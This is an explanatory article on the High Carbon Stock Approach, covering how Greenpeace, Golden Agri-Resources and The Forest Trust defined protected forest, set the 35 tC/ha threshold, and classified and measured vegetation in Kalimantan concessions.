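# The High Carbon Stock Approach: how campaigners and a palm oil company defined the forest that may not be cleared

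## Why did a promise to stop clearing forest need a new definition of forest?

The High Carbon Stock Approach (HCSA) is a method for deciding which parts of a tropical plantation company's land must stay forest and which the company may clear and plant. It grew out of a dispute over palm oil, a vegetable oil that is used in food, cosmetics and biofuel and comes mostly from Indonesia and Malaysia. The campaign group Greenpeace developed the method from late 2010 with Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), a company in the Sinar Mas group that it had been campaigning against. The Forest Trust (TFT), a non-profit consultancy now called the Earthworm Foundation, mediated between them. A Steering Group of companies and campaign groups took over the method in 2014, and dozens of firms in palm oil and in pulp and paper pledged to use it that year, according to the group's *The HCS Approach Toolkit* (2015),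 the first full manual.

The name "High Carbon Stock Approach" is slightly misleading, because the method uses carbon mainly to tell one kind of vegetation from another, and it produces a land-use map. Such a map became necessary in February 2011, when GAR promised that its plantations would have "no deforestation footprint" and neither the company nor its critics had a workable test of what that meant in practice.

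### What a concession contains

A concession is land that a government licenses to a company for development. Indonesia grants the licence in stages, and the area usually shrinks from one stage to the next. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the industry's main certification body, keeps summaries of its members' planting plans. One of these, *NPP Assessment Summary PT Sawit Mitra Abadi (PT SMA)*, covers a small extension in West Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo. The company received a location permit for 1,000 hectares, then a plantation business licence for 900, and planned to plant about 696 of those.

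Golden Agri-Resources (GAR) had much bigger concessions. In 2011 the partners surveyed four in Kalimantan, each between 14,000 and 20,000 hectares. The survey report by GAR and its Indonesian subsidiary SMART, *Laporan Penelitian Hutan Ber-Stok Karbon Tinggi* (2012), describes large tracts still under vegetation but heavily degraded by logging and shifting cultivation. According to the report, the Indonesian government gives companies location permits on land that it regards as already used and degraded, but villagers are often still using it. Forest Peoples Programme (2014), a group that defends the rights of people who live in forests, says governments hand out most concessions without first recognising the lands of local communities.

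The land in dispute is seldom untouched forest. Loggers have taken the big trees from much of it, and farmers have cleared plots there. Many of those plots are rotational fallow, which is farmland that a family leaves to regrow for years before clearing and cropping it again. An old fallow can look like forest from the air. *Developed countries*, an older guide to forest statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, treats "forest fallow" as a class halfway between forest and non-forest, because satellite images cannot realistically separate the fields from the regrowth and the uncleared patches. Some concessions have no old forest left. The RSPO summary for another company, PT Agriplus, records no primary forest. Oil palm already covered 51.3 per cent of the land, crops grown among trees 19.4 per cent and young shrub 16.2 per cent.

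On land like this, how much counts as forest depends heavily on the definition. If only undisturbed forest counts, a company can clear nearly everything and truthfully report no deforestation. Including all land where trees are growing back leaves the company almost no land to plant, and also counts farmers as deforesting when they clear fallow land to grow crops again.

### The campaign and the promise

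Since 2007, Greenpeace had campaigned against the palm oil trade by putting pressure on the companies that bought the oil. Unilever cancelled a €30 million contract with GAR in December 2009, and in March 2010 Greenpeace targeted Nestlé with a parody of a Kit Kat advertisement in which the chocolate finger was an orang-utan's. Nestlé, Kraft and Mars dropped GAR, according to the timeline in Greenpeace's *Giant Indonesian Palm Oil Company Announces plan to Halt Forest Destruction* (2011). On 17 May 2010 Nestlé published sourcing guidelines, which TFT had helped to write, and pledged in them to "protect High Carbon Stock forests".

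That was the first public use of the phrase, according to TFT's founder, Poynton, in *Speaking of Cooperation*. It was meant to cover not only primary forest but also secondary forest, meaning forest that has grown back or survived after disturbance, in its various stages of degradation. But no one had defined the term when it went into the supplier guidelines. When TFT and Nestlé met Nestlé's palm oil suppliers a week later, GAR was ready to go ahead and asked, "what do you mean by HCS forest?"

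GAR announced its Forest Conservation Policy on 9 February 2011. The company promised not to plant on peat, land of high conservation value or high carbon stock forest. It also promised to obtain the consent of local communities and to comply with the law and international certification rules. The policy applied to every plantation that GAR owned, managed or invested in, whatever the size of its stake. To identify high carbon stock forest, GAR set a provisional threshold of 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

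Early descriptions of the policy seemed to differ on whether GAR could still clear forest. On the day of the announcement, *Palm Oil Giant Vows To Spare Most Valuable Indonesian Rainforest* (Harvey, 2011) reported in the Guardian that the deal left GAR "free to exploit other areas of forest". *HCS Forest Study* (Dharsono, Perkasa and Maitar, 2012), later presented to an Indonesian government task force, described GAR's aim as "a no deforestation footprint". Both could be right if clearing some forest did not count as deforestation, but the field research meant to settle which forest counted had barely begun.

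### One hectare under the existing rules

Many rules about forests already existed, but they were hard to apply to an ordinary piece of land, so it took research to define the forest that the promise covered.

On a hypothetical hectare in a West Kalimantan concession, a family cleared the land twelve years ago, grew one or two crops of hill rice and moved to another plot. Trees have since grown back on their own. They are about eight metres tall, with touching crowns and few trunks thicker than 20 centimetres. The soil is ordinary mineral soil, and no rare animals live there.

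The best-known definition is the one governments use when they report their forest area to the UN. FAO's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2010 Terms and Definitions* (2010) defines forest as land of more than 0.5 hectares with trees higher than 5 metres and a canopy cover (the share of the ground under tree crowns) of more than 10 per cent, or with trees able to reach those thresholds where they stand. It excludes land mainly under agricultural or urban use. The imagined hectare easily meets the measurements, but its land use is harder to classify. FAO's notes count "abandoned shifting cultivation land" with regrowing trees as forest, so the hectare is forest if the family has left for good. If they plan to return next year to grow another rice crop, it is arguably a fallow field, and so agricultural land. The trees are the same in both cases, so a satellite image cannot show which one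 applies.

GAR, TFT and Greenpeace considered a canopy-cover test but dropped it, for reasons that GAR and SMART describe as mostly practical. They said that surveyors struggle to measure 10 per cent cover in a degraded patchwork and to separate natural forest from other tree cover. They also objected that the test misses regrowth that holds a lot of biomass but has not yet formed a canopy. This last objection applies only to the shortened definition they quoted, which gives just the area and canopy figures. The full definition includes young trees that can be expected to reach the threshold. That makes it even less suitable for a plantation company, because a plot abandoned two years ago, with knee-high saplings, would also count as forest.

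The definition also includes too much. It counts rubber and eucalyptus plantations as forest, even just after clear-cutting, as Mongabay's *In defining plantations as forest, FAO attracts criticism* (2017) reported. William Laurance, an ecologist at James Cook University, told Mongabay that plantations are "just nothing like natural forests". The definition excludes oil palm, so GAR could not have used this gap, but a pulp company could replace natural forest with eucalyptus and lose no forest area by FAO's count. None of this is quite a fault in the definition, which FAO wrote so that countries could calculate national totals in a comparable way. FAO describes its global definitions as "in a sense compromises", open to interpretation.

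Indonesian law gives a much clearer answer, but it is no use for this purpose because it depends on how official maps zone the land, not on what grows there. All of GAR's concessions lay in the zone for "other uses" (*areal penggunaan lain*, APL), where a company with the right permits may plant on grassland and old forest alike. Indonesia had also agreed with Norway to suspend new concessions on natural forest and peat, but this did not protect land already under licence.

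One 2011 forestry regulation did base its test on the trees themselves. It required a company to get a permit before harvesting timber where trees more than 30 centimetres thick held over 20 cubic metres of wood. The partners considered using this "20/30" rule but worried that a few large surviving trees could put a badly damaged stand above the threshold, while dense young regrowth fell below it. The imagined hectare would also fall below it because its trunks are thin.

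Then there was the conservation system that the palm oil industry already used. High Conservation Value (HCV) areas are places of outstanding or critical importance, under six headings:

- concentrations of biodiversity
- large landscapes where most native species still live in viable populations
- rare or threatened ecosystems
- basic services such as protecting a watershed
- land that meets a community's basic needs
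- places central to a community's cultural identity

RSPO rules already forbade members to clear old-growth forest or HCV land before GAR made its promise, according to a BBC report quoted in *Golden Agri TFT deal sets 35 tonnes* (Khor, 2011). The imagined hectare is twelve-year regrowth with common species, so it is neither old growth nor outstanding. It might qualify as HCV under the fifth heading if the family depends on it for food, but the assessor would then be protecting a rice field, not a forest. The HCS Approach Steering Group says the main gap is that many secondary forests store carbon, shelter wildlife and supply villagers but still do not count as HCV.

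Peat rules are easier to apply. Peat is waterlogged soil made of partly decayed plants, and draining it releases the very large amounts of carbon it holds. GAR banned new planting on peat of any depth in February 2010, a year before the wider policy, according to Golden Agri-Resources' *GAR Social and Environmental Policy* (2021). The ban does not cover forest on mineral soil, such as the imagined hectare.

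Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a community's right to agree to or refuse a project on its land, before the project starts and with a fair account of what it involves. The family, or their village, could use this right to keep GAR off the hectare, but if they agreed to the plantation, GAR would clear the trees. FPIC establishes who decides about the land but doesn't determine whether what grows there is forest.

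Golden Agri-Resources (GAR) could have obeyed the law, respected every High Conservation Value (HCV) area, stayed off peat and obtained consent, and still have cleared the regrowth. Its critics would have called that deforestation and GAR would have denied it, because the two sides had no agreed definition of forest.

### Six kinds of vegetation

The partners sorted land by what was growing on it. They worked from above-ground biomass, the dry weight of living vegetation above the soil, which they estimated from the diameters of trees. The 2012 study counted 47% of that weight as carbon, so a hectare with 100 tonnes of biomass holds 47 tonnes of carbon, written 47 tC/ha. Climate was part of the motive. According to The Jakarta Post's *Golden Agri vows stop destroying forests palm oil* (2011), Daud Dharsono, who ran SMART, presented the pledge as a way to cut carbon dioxide emissions as well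 as deforestation. The carbon figure also let the partners put a number on differences that a forester can see, because denser and more complex vegetation generally holds more carbon.

The final scheme divided vegetation into six classes. The 2012 study gave them Indonesian names and abbreviations, and the 2015 manual introduced the English names that are now standard.

| Name in the 2012 study | Name since 2015 | What grows there | HCS forest? |
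|---|---|---|---|
| High density forest (HK3) | High density forest | Remnant or advanced secondary forest, close to primary condition | Yes |
| Medium density forest (HK2) | Medium density forest | Remnant forest, more disturbed | Yes |
| Low density forest (HK1) | Low density forest | Apparently remnant forest, highly disturbed and recovering | Yes |
| Old scrub (*belukar tua*, BT) | Young regenerating forest | Mostly young regrowth, with occasional older patches | Yes |
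| Young scrub (*belukar muda*, BM) | Scrub | Recently cleared land with some woody regrowth and grass-like cover | No |
| Cleared or open land (*lahan terbuka*, LT) | Open land | Very recently cleared land, mostly grass or crops | No |

"HCS forest" here means forest that the method considers for protection, and a later step decides the fate of each patch. The line runs between the fourth and fifth rows. In 2012 it separated two kinds of scrub. Three years later the kind just above the line was called "forest" while the other was still called scrub, though the manual had not moved either of them across the line.

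The imagined hectare, with its closed cover of young trees, fits the fourth row, young regenerating forest, so GAR would have to consider it for protection. If the soil had been poorer and the trees sparser, the same twelve years might have left it in the fifth row, open to planting. The family's plans for the land do not affect the classification. *Missing the forest for the data?* (Cheyns, Silva-Castañeda and Aubert, 2020) notes that in the first trials, younger fallows were classified as "degraded" land available for oil palm and older ones as forest to protect, although both were farmland to the people who farmed them.

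### What the definition had to do

GAR's customers were pressing their suppliers for "transparent and auditable procedures", as Greenpeace's *Identifying High Carbon Stock (HCS) Forest for Protection* (2013) put it, so a sincere promise was not enough. A definition of forest that would satisfy them had to work for people in very different positions.

A plantation manager needs to know where to stop before clearing starts, which in practice means having a boundary on a map rather than a judgement about how valuable the trees are. A buyer in Switzerland, who will probably never see the concession, needs a way to check the supplier's map independently. A critic has the hardest job, because the trees have usually gone by the time anyone suspects a breach. To prove it, the critic has to show what stood there before, using records that the company does not control.

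An early check suggests that outsiders could, to some extent, test whether GAR was keeping to its line. International Business Times' *Palm Oil Giant Keeping its High Carbon Forest Commitment* reports that, about fifteen months after the agreement, the activist group Greenomics compared satellite images with permit data and concluded that SMART was keeping its commitment to spare land above 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare. The same records could have shown the opposite. But neither satellite images nor permits measure carbon, so such a check is only as reliable as the link between the tonnage and how the vegetation looks from above.

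## How was the line set at 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare?

Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), Greenpeace and The Forest Trust (TFT) settled on 35 tonnes in a hotel meeting room in Jakarta in November 2010, when none of them knew what a forest with that much carbon looked like. The main account of the meeting is *The history of the contentious number behind zero deforestation commitments* (Mongabay, 2014), by TFT's founder, Scott Poynton. He wrote it when parts of the industry were attacking the number, so he had an interest in showing that it was reasonable, but he is candid about how little the group knew when they chose it.

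### The Jakarta meetings

Poynton and GAR's staff had begun in September by reviewing the existing definitions of forest, but none of them helped. Poynton complains that FAO's definition would have counted most parks in Jakarta as forest. The complaint is a little unfair, since the full definition excludes land in urban use. Poynton and the staff wrote up their ideas in a paper, sent it to Greenpeace in early October, and met the campaigners on Friday 5 November and again the following Monday.

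Greenpeace had often heard that new plantations would go only on "degraded" land, but the assurance meant little because most countries' laws do not define the word. It wanted a line that GAR would keep to even when doing so hurt the company. GAR still had land it meant to plant and did not want to be the only company that held back. TFT wanted a rule that the rest of the industry could adopt, and Poynton thought this ruled out any definition that took PhD-level research to apply.

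According to Cheyns and colleagues, who interviewed people from all three organisations, the negotiators made three demands on the definition. It had to be easy for plantation managers to use and cheaper than a biodiversity study. It had to work anywhere. And it had to be "viable", which meant both that the forest it protected could survive and that the plantation could still make money. These demands conflict. A single number is cheap to apply and easy to use in different countries, but forests differ, and a number that suits Borneo may be wrong for West Africa.

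In *Mesurer la forêt pour lutter contre la déforestation ?* (2016), the sociologists Aubert, Herman and Laurans describe the result as a compromise between an "industrial" way of judging worth, by efficiency, and a "green" one. They add that the compromise was possible only because one side had first created a balance of power. That side was presumably Greenpeace, whose campaign had already driven away several of GAR's largest customers.

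After lunch on the Monday, Poynton stood up and wrote a large "35" on the flip chart. He told the others that five sources pointed to a boundary at 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare (tC/ha) or between 35 and 40:

- the RSPO's greenhouse gas working group, which was considering 35
- a climate unit reporting to Indonesia's president, which was looking at 35 to 40
- research by the conservation group Wetlands International
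- independent researchers who had studied forests in Kalimantan
- Greenpeace's own review of the literature

Greenpeace then asked whether GAR would respect the threshold if fieldwork showed that 70 per cent of a concession was off-limits, or abandon it and plant anyway. GAR's negotiators consulted their leaders and replied a day later that the company would respect the threshold, provided that other companies did the same and that Indonesian law allowed it.

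Both conditions were substantial. Everyone in the negotiations understood that the law did not then allow a company to set aside forest in this way, so GAR also undertook to lobby the ministries. On a strict reading, GAR had agreed to something that it could not yet lawfully do and that its competitors had not agreed to. In its Forest Conservation Policy of February 2011, GAR stated the conditions more mildly. It recognised that the government played "a critical role" and that other companies "should address" the issue, and it committed itself to promoting the idea across the industry. The policy also allowed the provisional 35 tC/ha to change after fieldwork and consultation.

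A joint team had gone to Kalimantan the week after the meeting to measure some plots, ranging from badly degraded land to dense forest. Poynton calls the trip a "look-see" with no strong scientific basis. The proper survey came in 2011, after GAR had published the number.

### The tests they dropped

The partners first tried to define forest by canopy cover. GAR mapped 13 concessions that contained forest and were due for planting, sorted the vegetation by canopy, and added what Greenpeace had seen on earlier flights over some of them. It then chose places with more vegetation for field visits. FAO's threshold of 10 per cent canopy cover proved impractical as a definition of forest, so analysts dropped the fixed percentage but kept using canopy density in satellite images to draw the vegetation classes.

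Golden Agri-Resources and SMART consulted experts on the Indonesian "20/30" rule, which counts only the timber in thick trunks. One of them, David Lamb of the University of Queensland, made the general comment that biodiversity and the surrounding landscape should also be taken into account.

That comment is a reason to doubt any single measurement, and carbon has much the same weakness as timber volume. A tree 60 centimetres thick holds about 1.76 tonnes of carbon, according to the formula GAR and SMART used to convert trunk width. Twenty such trees in a hectare of grass would hold about 35 tonnes, enough for the hectare to meet the threshold. A carbon figure works better than the 20/30 rule for dense young regrowth because it counts thin trunks. Above-ground biomass was also fairly cheap to estimate, since a crew could measure trunks in sample plots and analysts could use satellite images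 to extend the results to the rest of a concession.

### Where the number came from

Poynton presented his five sources as agreeing on where forest ends, but at least one seems to have started instead from how much carbon an oil palm plantation holds.

The RSPO had argued about this a year earlier. According to Mongabay's *Impasse over palm oil emissions at RSPO meeting* (2009), environmental groups tried to make members plant only on land that stored less carbon than oil palm itself, which they put at 40 tC/ha averaged over the life of a plantation. Producers questioned the science, and the meeting ended with only an agreement to convene a second working group on greenhouse gases. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART cite a 2009 review from the RSPO's working group for an average of 35.3 tC/ha for oil palm over a 25-year rotation. That is very close to the number on Poynton's flip chart, and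 the working group was most likely considering 35 because it is about the average for oil palm.

A company plants palms, harvests fruit for about 25 years, then fells the palms and replants. The carbon on the land starts near zero and climbs until felling. If growth were steady, a plantation that averaged 35.3 tonnes per hectare would hold about 71 just before felling. The figure of 35 tC/ha therefore makes more sense as the average over the whole cycle, as GAR and SMART present it, than as the stock of a "mature" plantation, as Cheyns and colleagues describe it.

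*Carbon Footprint of Indonesian Palm Oil Production* (Dewi, Khasanah and colleagues, 2009) gave a slightly higher figure. Dewi and colleagues measured palms on two estates, one in Sumatra and one in Kalimantan, and estimated averages of 38.8 and 39.2 tC/ha over 25 years. They advised companies that wanted to avoid a "carbon debt", meaning carbon released by clearing that the new crop has to reabsorb, to convert only shrub and grassland holding less than 40 tC/ha. On the Kalimantan estate, however, more than 90 per cent of the oil palm stood on former forest.

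Golden Agri-Resources and SMART quote this advice in support of their threshold, but concede that the figure was "at first subjective". They also cite two sources that do concern forest. One is a personal communication from an expert, de Boer, who thought 35 acceptable as long as the estimate counted only trees at least 5 centimetres thick. The other is a survey from 2000 in Jambi, Sumatra, which put the lower end of secondary forest at about 32 tC/ha and concluded that such forest could regenerate naturally. This is thin evidence for a threshold that would decide what happened to whole concessions. Taken literally, the Jambi figure also implies that some recovering forest, with between 32 and 35 tC/ha, would fall below the threshold and could be cleared.

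### The carbon arithmetic

A company that wants to avoid a carbon debt can subtract the carbon in the vegetation it would clear from the average carbon in the plantation that would replace it. The 2011 survey found an average of 60 tonnes of carbon per hectare in young regenerating forest, the lowest class the method protects, and 27 in scrub, the highest class a company may clear. The results depend slightly on whose estimate for oil palm is used.

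| Land cleared | Carbon before | Change if palm averages 35.3 | Change if palm averages 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young regenerating forest | 60 | −24.7 | −21 |
| Scrub | 27 | +8.3 | +12 |

A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it combines with oxygen. Replacing a hectare of young regenerating forest with palm releases a net total of about 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while replacing a hectare of scrub absorbs about 30.

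Clearing scrub releases its 27 tonnes of carbon more or less at once, and palms growing steadily towards 71 tonnes would need nearly ten years to store that much again.

The carbon gain from clearing scrub may also be smaller than it looks, because the survey left out every stem under 5 centimetres thick. This hardly matters in old forest, where nearly all the carbon is in bigger trees. But scrub is mostly thin stems, and Golden Agri-Resources and SMART acknowledge that its true carbon content may be considerably higher than their figure. If the uncounted stems hold more than about 8 tonnes per hectare, clearing scrub causes a net loss of carbon too.

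It is also uncertain how much carbon the soil loses. Khasanah, van Noordwijk and colleagues, in *Carbon neutral?*, found no change in the carbon stock of mineral soils under Indonesian oil palm, whether or not the land had been forest. The French news site Enerzine reported research which concluded instead that the loss of carbon from soils other than peat is too large to ignore. If that is right, the break-even point is below 35 tonnes per hectare, because the palms have to make up for carbon lost from the soil as well as from the vegetation.

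Published estimates nevertheless support a line somewhere around 35 tC/ha. Lucey, Hill and colleagues (2014), in *Change in carbon stocks arising from land-use conversion to oil palm plantations*, reviewed the estimates for Malaysia and Indonesia and put the average for oil palm at 30 to 40 tC/ha. They were reasonably confident that converting even heavily degraded forest loses carbon, and that converting shrub land loses none or gains a little. Poynton was reassured by their cut-off of 40 tC/ha for "low" carbon stock, but he passed over their warning that carbon should not be the only criterion for deciding what to convert, and their advice to avoid all degraded forest until better guidelines existed.

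### Why "high" carbon starts so low

Thirty-five tonnes per hectare is low for a tropical forest. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART note that primary forest near the equator can hold over 200 tC/ha, including roots, and that a reader might reasonably expect "high carbon" to mean 150 tC/ha or more.

Part of the gap arises because the method counts living trees above a certain size but ignores roots, dead wood and small stems. Poynton says that this captures only about half the carbon present, and that the negotiators allowed for it when they set the threshold. By his estimate, a hectare measured at 35 tonnes holds about 70. Greenpeace insisted for the same reason that the method was never meant for carbon accounting.

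The main reason is that the partners wanted to protect land that could become proper forest again, so they defined "high carbon stock" to include potential carbon, meaning the carbon that trees would accumulate as they grew. Golden Agri-Resources' *Path to No Deforestation* (2012), a set of slides for a Greenpeace workshop, gives the aim as letting the conserved area "revert to its natural ecological function as a forest". On this view, the hectare of twelve-year regrowth imagined earlier deserves protection for what it may be in fifty years, even though it now holds less than a third as much carbon as the densest forest in the survey.

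GAR and SMART openly say they assumed that the 35-tonne figure would also represent the forest's diversity and other values, and that they made no full biological survey. The assumption is plausible, since land with large trees and several layers of vegetation usually offers more places for wildlife to live. But Lucey and colleagues caution that carbon stocks are "not necessarily a good indicator of other values". The concessions studied in West Kalimantan included heath forest, where thin-trunked trees dominate naturally, so a carbon test would tend to underrate it. They also included rubber and mixed gardens, which the surveyors left out because they were interested in natural forest. They could not have made that decision from carbon alone, because such gardens can hold a lot of it.

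### Two reasons for one line

The partners thus justified 35 tonnes on the grounds that planting oil palm on land below the line adds no carbon to the atmosphere, and that land above the line can recover as forest. These two criteria gave roughly the same threshold in Kalimantan, but they could give different thresholds elsewhere.

Scrub shows most clearly how avoiding carbon debt differs from protecting potential forest. At 27 tC/ha, it holds less carbon than the average for palm, so a company that cares only about carbon debt may plant it. Yet much scrub is forest at an earlier stage. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART concede that if the logging, burning or farming stopped, scrub might grow back into forest with far more carbon, and they recommended further research on whether to count it. If the aim is to protect potential carbon, it is hard to see why the line should be 35 tonnes and not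 20. The partners chose 35 largely for practical reasons, because they needed a line that people could apply in the field and had to leave some land for planting. Some scrub could still be kept where it joined larger blocks of protected forest.

Another problem is that the break-even point depends on which crop the company plants. Annual crops hold less than 20 tC/ha, according to Lucey and colleagues, so a soy company that wanted to avoid a carbon debt would have to leave the 27-tonne scrub alone, while a palm oil company could clear the same scrub. The break-even point therefore cannot define forest, because whether land is forest does not depend on what someone intends to grow there, though it may be a sensible rule about emissions. The problem has some practical importance, since Cheyns and colleagues report that soybean and cocoa companies had also begun to take an interest in the method.

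Carbon accounting also lets a company clear old forest if it offsets the carbon elsewhere, which forest protection does not allow. Dewi and colleagues list, as one option for companies, "neutralising" a carbon debt by restoring larger areas elsewhere or buying emission credits. Greenpeace objected when a rival group of palm oil companies sponsored a study built on carbon neutrality. Eco-Business' *When is tree-cutting deforestation?* quotes its complaint of "massive holes" in that approach, which Greenpeace thought could weaken the existing promises. Greenpeace was right to object, but the 35-tonne figure it had agreed to in Jakarta was also based in good part on carbon accounting.

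To judge whether badly degraded land can grow back into forest, Lucey and colleagues suggest checking whether it still has dipterocarps, the family of tall trees typical of South-East Asian rainforest. This is closer to what the partners wanted to know than any carbon figure. But it requires sending out people who can identify tree species, and the negotiators had wanted something cheaper than a biodiversity study.

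The exact number mattered less than the argument over it suggests, because any threshold from 28 to 59 would have put scrub on one side and young regenerating forest on the other. The survey's averages for those two classes were 27 and 60. Poynton writes that the midpoint is "around 35-40", and that this reassured the partners. It is actually 43.5, but the error makes no difference to the map. The partners had sorted the vegetation into six classes, and by 2013 Greenpeace was explaining that the boundary between scrub and young regenerating forest depended largely on the structure and density of the vegetation. It expected the same six classes to apply across the humid tropics with different tonnages attached, so a definition that worked anywhere had to rest on the classes.

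The industry still opposed the number. Calen May-Tobin of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, said in Eco-Business' *Row erupts over magic number that could save forests from palm oil* that companies worried about the threshold "because it doesn't allow them to clear land". Poynton called the figure a "mirage" and said opponents had treated a provisional number as final. He had a point, but GAR had put the number in its policy, and a figure was much easier to quote and attack than a description of scrub. By the time the first full manual came out in 2015, the method had no fixed carbon threshold, according to Innovation Forum's *High carbon stock spat*.

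## How is the land measured, and what did the first survey find?

To protect young regenerating forest, the partners had to map the boundary between it and scrub. They could not measure every tree on a concession of 20,000 hectares, so they used satellite images to sort the land into classes and plots on the ground to estimate the average carbon per hectare in each class.

They worked out the details in 2011 in the four Kalimantan concessions. They had no earlier study to follow and changed the procedure as they went. Some of those changes affect how reliable the results are.

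### Sorting the images

The team started with pictures from the Landsat and SPOT satellites. The SPOT images divided the ground into squares 10 or 20 metres across, so one square might hold the crown of one big tree or dozens of saplings. Dense forest looks dark green and coarse in these images, while young scrub looks pale green and smooth.

In the first concession, the analysts used unsupervised classification, in which software groups the squares by similarity without predefined categories. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART say they hoped to automate the sorting and so rely less on personal judgement. The software produced 16 groups, ranked from dense vegetation to open land. When crews measured plots in these groups, estimated carbon fell as the vegetation thinned, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The analysts then merged the 16 groups into six with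 similar canopies, and found some significant differences between them.

In the next two concessions they used the same 16 groups but merged them by eye before the fieldwork. In the fourth they gave up on the software, which was meant to remove personal judgement, and drew all six classes by eye. After visiting the land they moved some boundaries to fit what they had seen. They then redrew the first three concessions by eye as well, so the final maps depended entirely on personal judgement.

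Lang, Schindler and Wegner (2021) argue in *High carbon stock mapping at large scale with optical satellite imagery* that someone looking at a picture taken from straight above can at best rank patches of vegetation, and has practically no way to judge how tall the trees are or how much carbon they hold.

To keep their judgements consistent, the 2011 team wrote an interpretation key, starting from a government guide to forest inventories. The key separates the denser classes partly by canopy cover, which is over 70 per cent for high density forest, 40 to 70 for medium and 10 to 40 for low. But it gives the same figure, under 10 per cent, for young regenerating forest, scrub and open land. Dense regrowth can shade the ground completely, so the key presumably counts only the crowns of larger trees. The analyst therefore has to rely on other signs to tell young regenerating forest from scrub,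 the boundary that decides what a company may clear.

| Sign | Young regenerating forest | Scrub |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Medium to light green | Light green |
| Texture | Slightly rough to smooth | Smooth |
| Position | Fairly far from villages and roads | Close to villages and roads |
| Farming or other activity | Probably began over ten years ago | Probably began less than ten years ago |
| Usual trunk thickness | 10–20 cm | 2–10 cm |

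A hectare of twelve-year regrowth would qualify for protection by its age and probably by the thickness of its trunks, but no one can see either directly in a satellite image. Location is the least reliable sign. Land near a village is more likely to have been farmed recently, but the same young trees can grow near a village or far from one. An analyst who follows the classification key is more likely to call them scrub if they stand beside a road.

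A single hectare of regrowth would not have shown up on these maps anyway, because the analysts mapped only patches of at least 10 hectares. If open land surrounded the regrowth, they would have mapped the whole area as open land.

The procedure later used software again. Indonesian training slides from Tools for Transformation (2017) describe how a program sorts the image into 24 groups, a field team checks them, and an analyst corrects them and merges them into the usual six classes. The program can repeat its part exactly on another concession, but a person still decides how to merge the groups, and therefore where forest ends.

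### From a tree trunk to tonnes per hectare

The team used a provisional map to choose where to measure. In the first concession, crews set out plots every 200 metres along straight lines. In the later ones, they placed plots at random within the classes that interested them most, located them with hand-held GPS receivers, and left out those they could not reach. They aimed for about 25 plots in each class likely to lie near 35 tC/ha, and at least 15 in each of the others.

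Each plot is a rectangle of 10 by 50 metres, which is a twentieth of a hectare. The crew measures every tree in it that is at least 20 centimetres thick at 1.3 metres above the ground, the standard height for measuring trunks. The crew also measures trees from 5 up to 20 centimetres thick, but only in a 10 by 10 metre square within the plot, because thin trees are usually so numerous that a smaller sample is enough. The 2011 crews recorded the species and thickness of each tree on a numbered tag, so that someone could check them later. They also photographed the plot facing north, south, east, west and straight up.

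The most direct way to find the carbon in a tree is to fell it, dry it, burn it and weigh the carbon dioxide. The team could not do that, so it used a general equation for moist tropical forest that Sandra Brown had published in 1997:

biomass in kilograms = 42.69 − 12.8*D* + 1.242*D*²

Here *D* is the thickness of the trunk in centimetres. The result times 0.47 is the weight of carbon.

Suppose a crew finds eight trees of 10 centimetres in the small square and two of 30 centimetres in the rectangle. For a 10-centimetre tree the equation gives 42.69 − 128 + 124.2, or about 38.9 kilograms of biomass, of which 18.3 kilograms is carbon. The eight trees hold 146 kilograms of carbon. The square is a hundredth of a hectare, so this is 14.6 tonnes per hectare.

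A 30-centimetre tree has a biomass of 42.69 − 384 + 1,117.8, or about 776 kilograms, of which 365 kilograms is carbon. Two of them hold 730 kilograms of carbon. The rectangle is a twentieth of a hectare, so they too add 14.6 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

The whole plot holds about 29 tC/ha, which is below the threshold. A third 30-centimetre tree would add 7.3 tC/ha and bring the total to about 36.5, which is above it. A single 60-centimetre tree in an otherwise bare plot would also exceed the threshold, at 35.2 tC/ha.

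The equation comes from trees between 5 and 148 centimetres thick, many of them from East Kalimantan, and it does not work for thinner ones. It puts a 2-centimetre sapling at 22 kilograms, more than the roughly 10 kilograms it gives for a 5-centimetre tree. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART say they left out thin stems because measuring them was exhausting and seemed to change the results little, but including saplings would also have required a different equation.

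The method averages all the plots in a class, because a single tree can push one plot across the line, and treats the whole class either as forest to be considered for protection or as land that may be cleared. A plot with 29 tC/ha still counts as HCS forest if it lies in an area mapped as young regenerating forest, and one with 36.5 tC/ha may be cleared if it lies in scrub. A crew's visit changes the status of the spot it measured only if someone concludes from the visit that the map is wrong and moves the boundary.

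### The averages

The crews visited 431 plots, and the team used 317 of them in the final analysis. Those 317 plots cover a little under 16 hectares, in four concessions with a combined area of at least 56,000 hectares.

| Class | Plots used | Average (tC/ha) | 90 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High density forest | 12 | 192 | ±81 |
| Medium density forest | 10 | 166 | ±51 |
| Low density forest | 64 | 107 | ±11 |
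| Young regenerating forest | 77 | 60 | ±7 |
| Scrub | 63 | 27 | ±6 |
| Open land | 91 | 17 | ±6 |

The margin shows how uncertain the average is. If the team had repeated the whole survey many times, about nine in ten of the ranges calculated this way would have contained the true average. The figure for open land may be a mistake, since the study's summary gives 14, which is also the average of its figures for the separate concessions. Both numbers are far below 35.

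The averages for the two decisive classes varied little between concessions. Young regenerating forest held between 56 and 67 tC/ha in all four, and scrub held 27 to 29 in the three where crews measured it. This is the best evidence in the study that the classes reflect real differences in vegetation, because arbitrary categories would probably have given different averages in different places. But the same team drew all four maps, so the evidence is weaker than four independent trials would provide.

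The team then used a Scheffé test, which compares every pair of classes and sets a stricter standard to allow for the number of comparisons. A difference counted as significant if its score exceeded 3.349. The whole method depends on the boundary between young regenerating forest and scrub, and the difference between those two classes passed fairly narrowly, with a score of 3.79.

The Scheffé test probably makes the difference look weaker than it is, because it uses one measure of spread for all six classes. The spread is very large in dense forest, where a small plot may or may not contain a giant tree. If only the margins for the two classes are used, the gap of 33 tonnes is nearly six times its standard error (the usual measure of how far chance might shift a result), compared with less than four in the Scheffé test. The average hectare of young regenerating forest almost certainly held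 more carbon than the average hectare of scrub.

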